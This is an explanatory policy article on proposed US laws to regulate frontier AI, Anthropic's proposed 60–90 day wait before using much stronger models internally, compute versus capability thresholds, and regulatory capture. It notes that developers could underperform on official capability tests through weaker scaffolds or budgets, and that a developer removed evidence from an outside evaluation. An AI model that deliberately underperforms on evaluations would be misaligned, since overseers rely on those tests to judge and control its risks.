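Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. It therefore depends least on the quality of today's tests, although the regulator would need good evidence to defend a decision to block a model.

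Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Doing an assessment of that size for each of 24 major releases a year would occupy about 14 people full-time. The government could easily afford that, though an approval process would also have to cover weapons, hacking and other dangers. The delay is a harder problem, because each model might wait 11 weeks and the regulator could still find that the tests don't rule out the danger.

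The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Current measurements are too uncertain to enforce such a limit. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about task difficulty, so a company accused of exceeding the limit could choose an assumption that put it under the limit.

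Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then, so a test that Congress had in mind when it passed the law would probably be useless by the time the law took effect. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule could work without an official test, because a court would judge harm that had already happened.

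### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

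The wait would apply to internal use, where automated research would have its effect. An assessment as deep as METR's, which took 11 weeks (77 days), would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Neither would leave time to build a new set of long tasks, which took METR about a year, so evaluators would need to have tests ready beforehand for a model stronger than any they had seen.

If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by at most a third to a half. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

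Someone also has to decide which models count as "much stronger". Developers could release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait, so the rule would have to compare each new model with the last one that was subject to the wait. The comparison also depends on which test is used. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it in software engineering, which probably matters more for building the next model.

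### Measuring compute or capabilities

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to count. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less than that. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

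Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which make a fixed compute limit less useful every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

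This is a strong argument for measuring what models can do. But a regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. Capability rules would also change developers' incentives. Today a developer wants high scores because they attract customers. If a high score led to a 90-day wait, the developer might choose a weaker scaffold or a smaller budget for the official test. Evaluators would therefore have to run the tests themselves and try hard to get the model's best performance.

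### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Large AI companies can afford auditors, lawyers and months of testing more easily than small ones, so requiring these could protect the large companies from competition. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which is consistent with the charge.

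In the plan's defense, the heaviest duties could fall on the companies that propose them. New York already exempts developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same. Requiring companies to wait before using a much stronger model would mostly slow the leading companies and give others time to catch up. But it would also slow a new company whose second model was far better than its first, unless the rule applied only to models near the state of the art.

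The charge is more convincing when applied to who designs the tests. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body could favor tests that its members' models already pass, or that only its members can afford to run.

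Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May review and an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing in either. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests before METR signed off on it. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

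The terms are improving in some ways. Companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, although METR warned that its pilot wasn't designed to provide strong accountability. A law could give evaluators the right to access models and to publish their conclusions without a company's permission. That would answer part of Sacks's objection, because companies would no longer control what the public learns from the tests.
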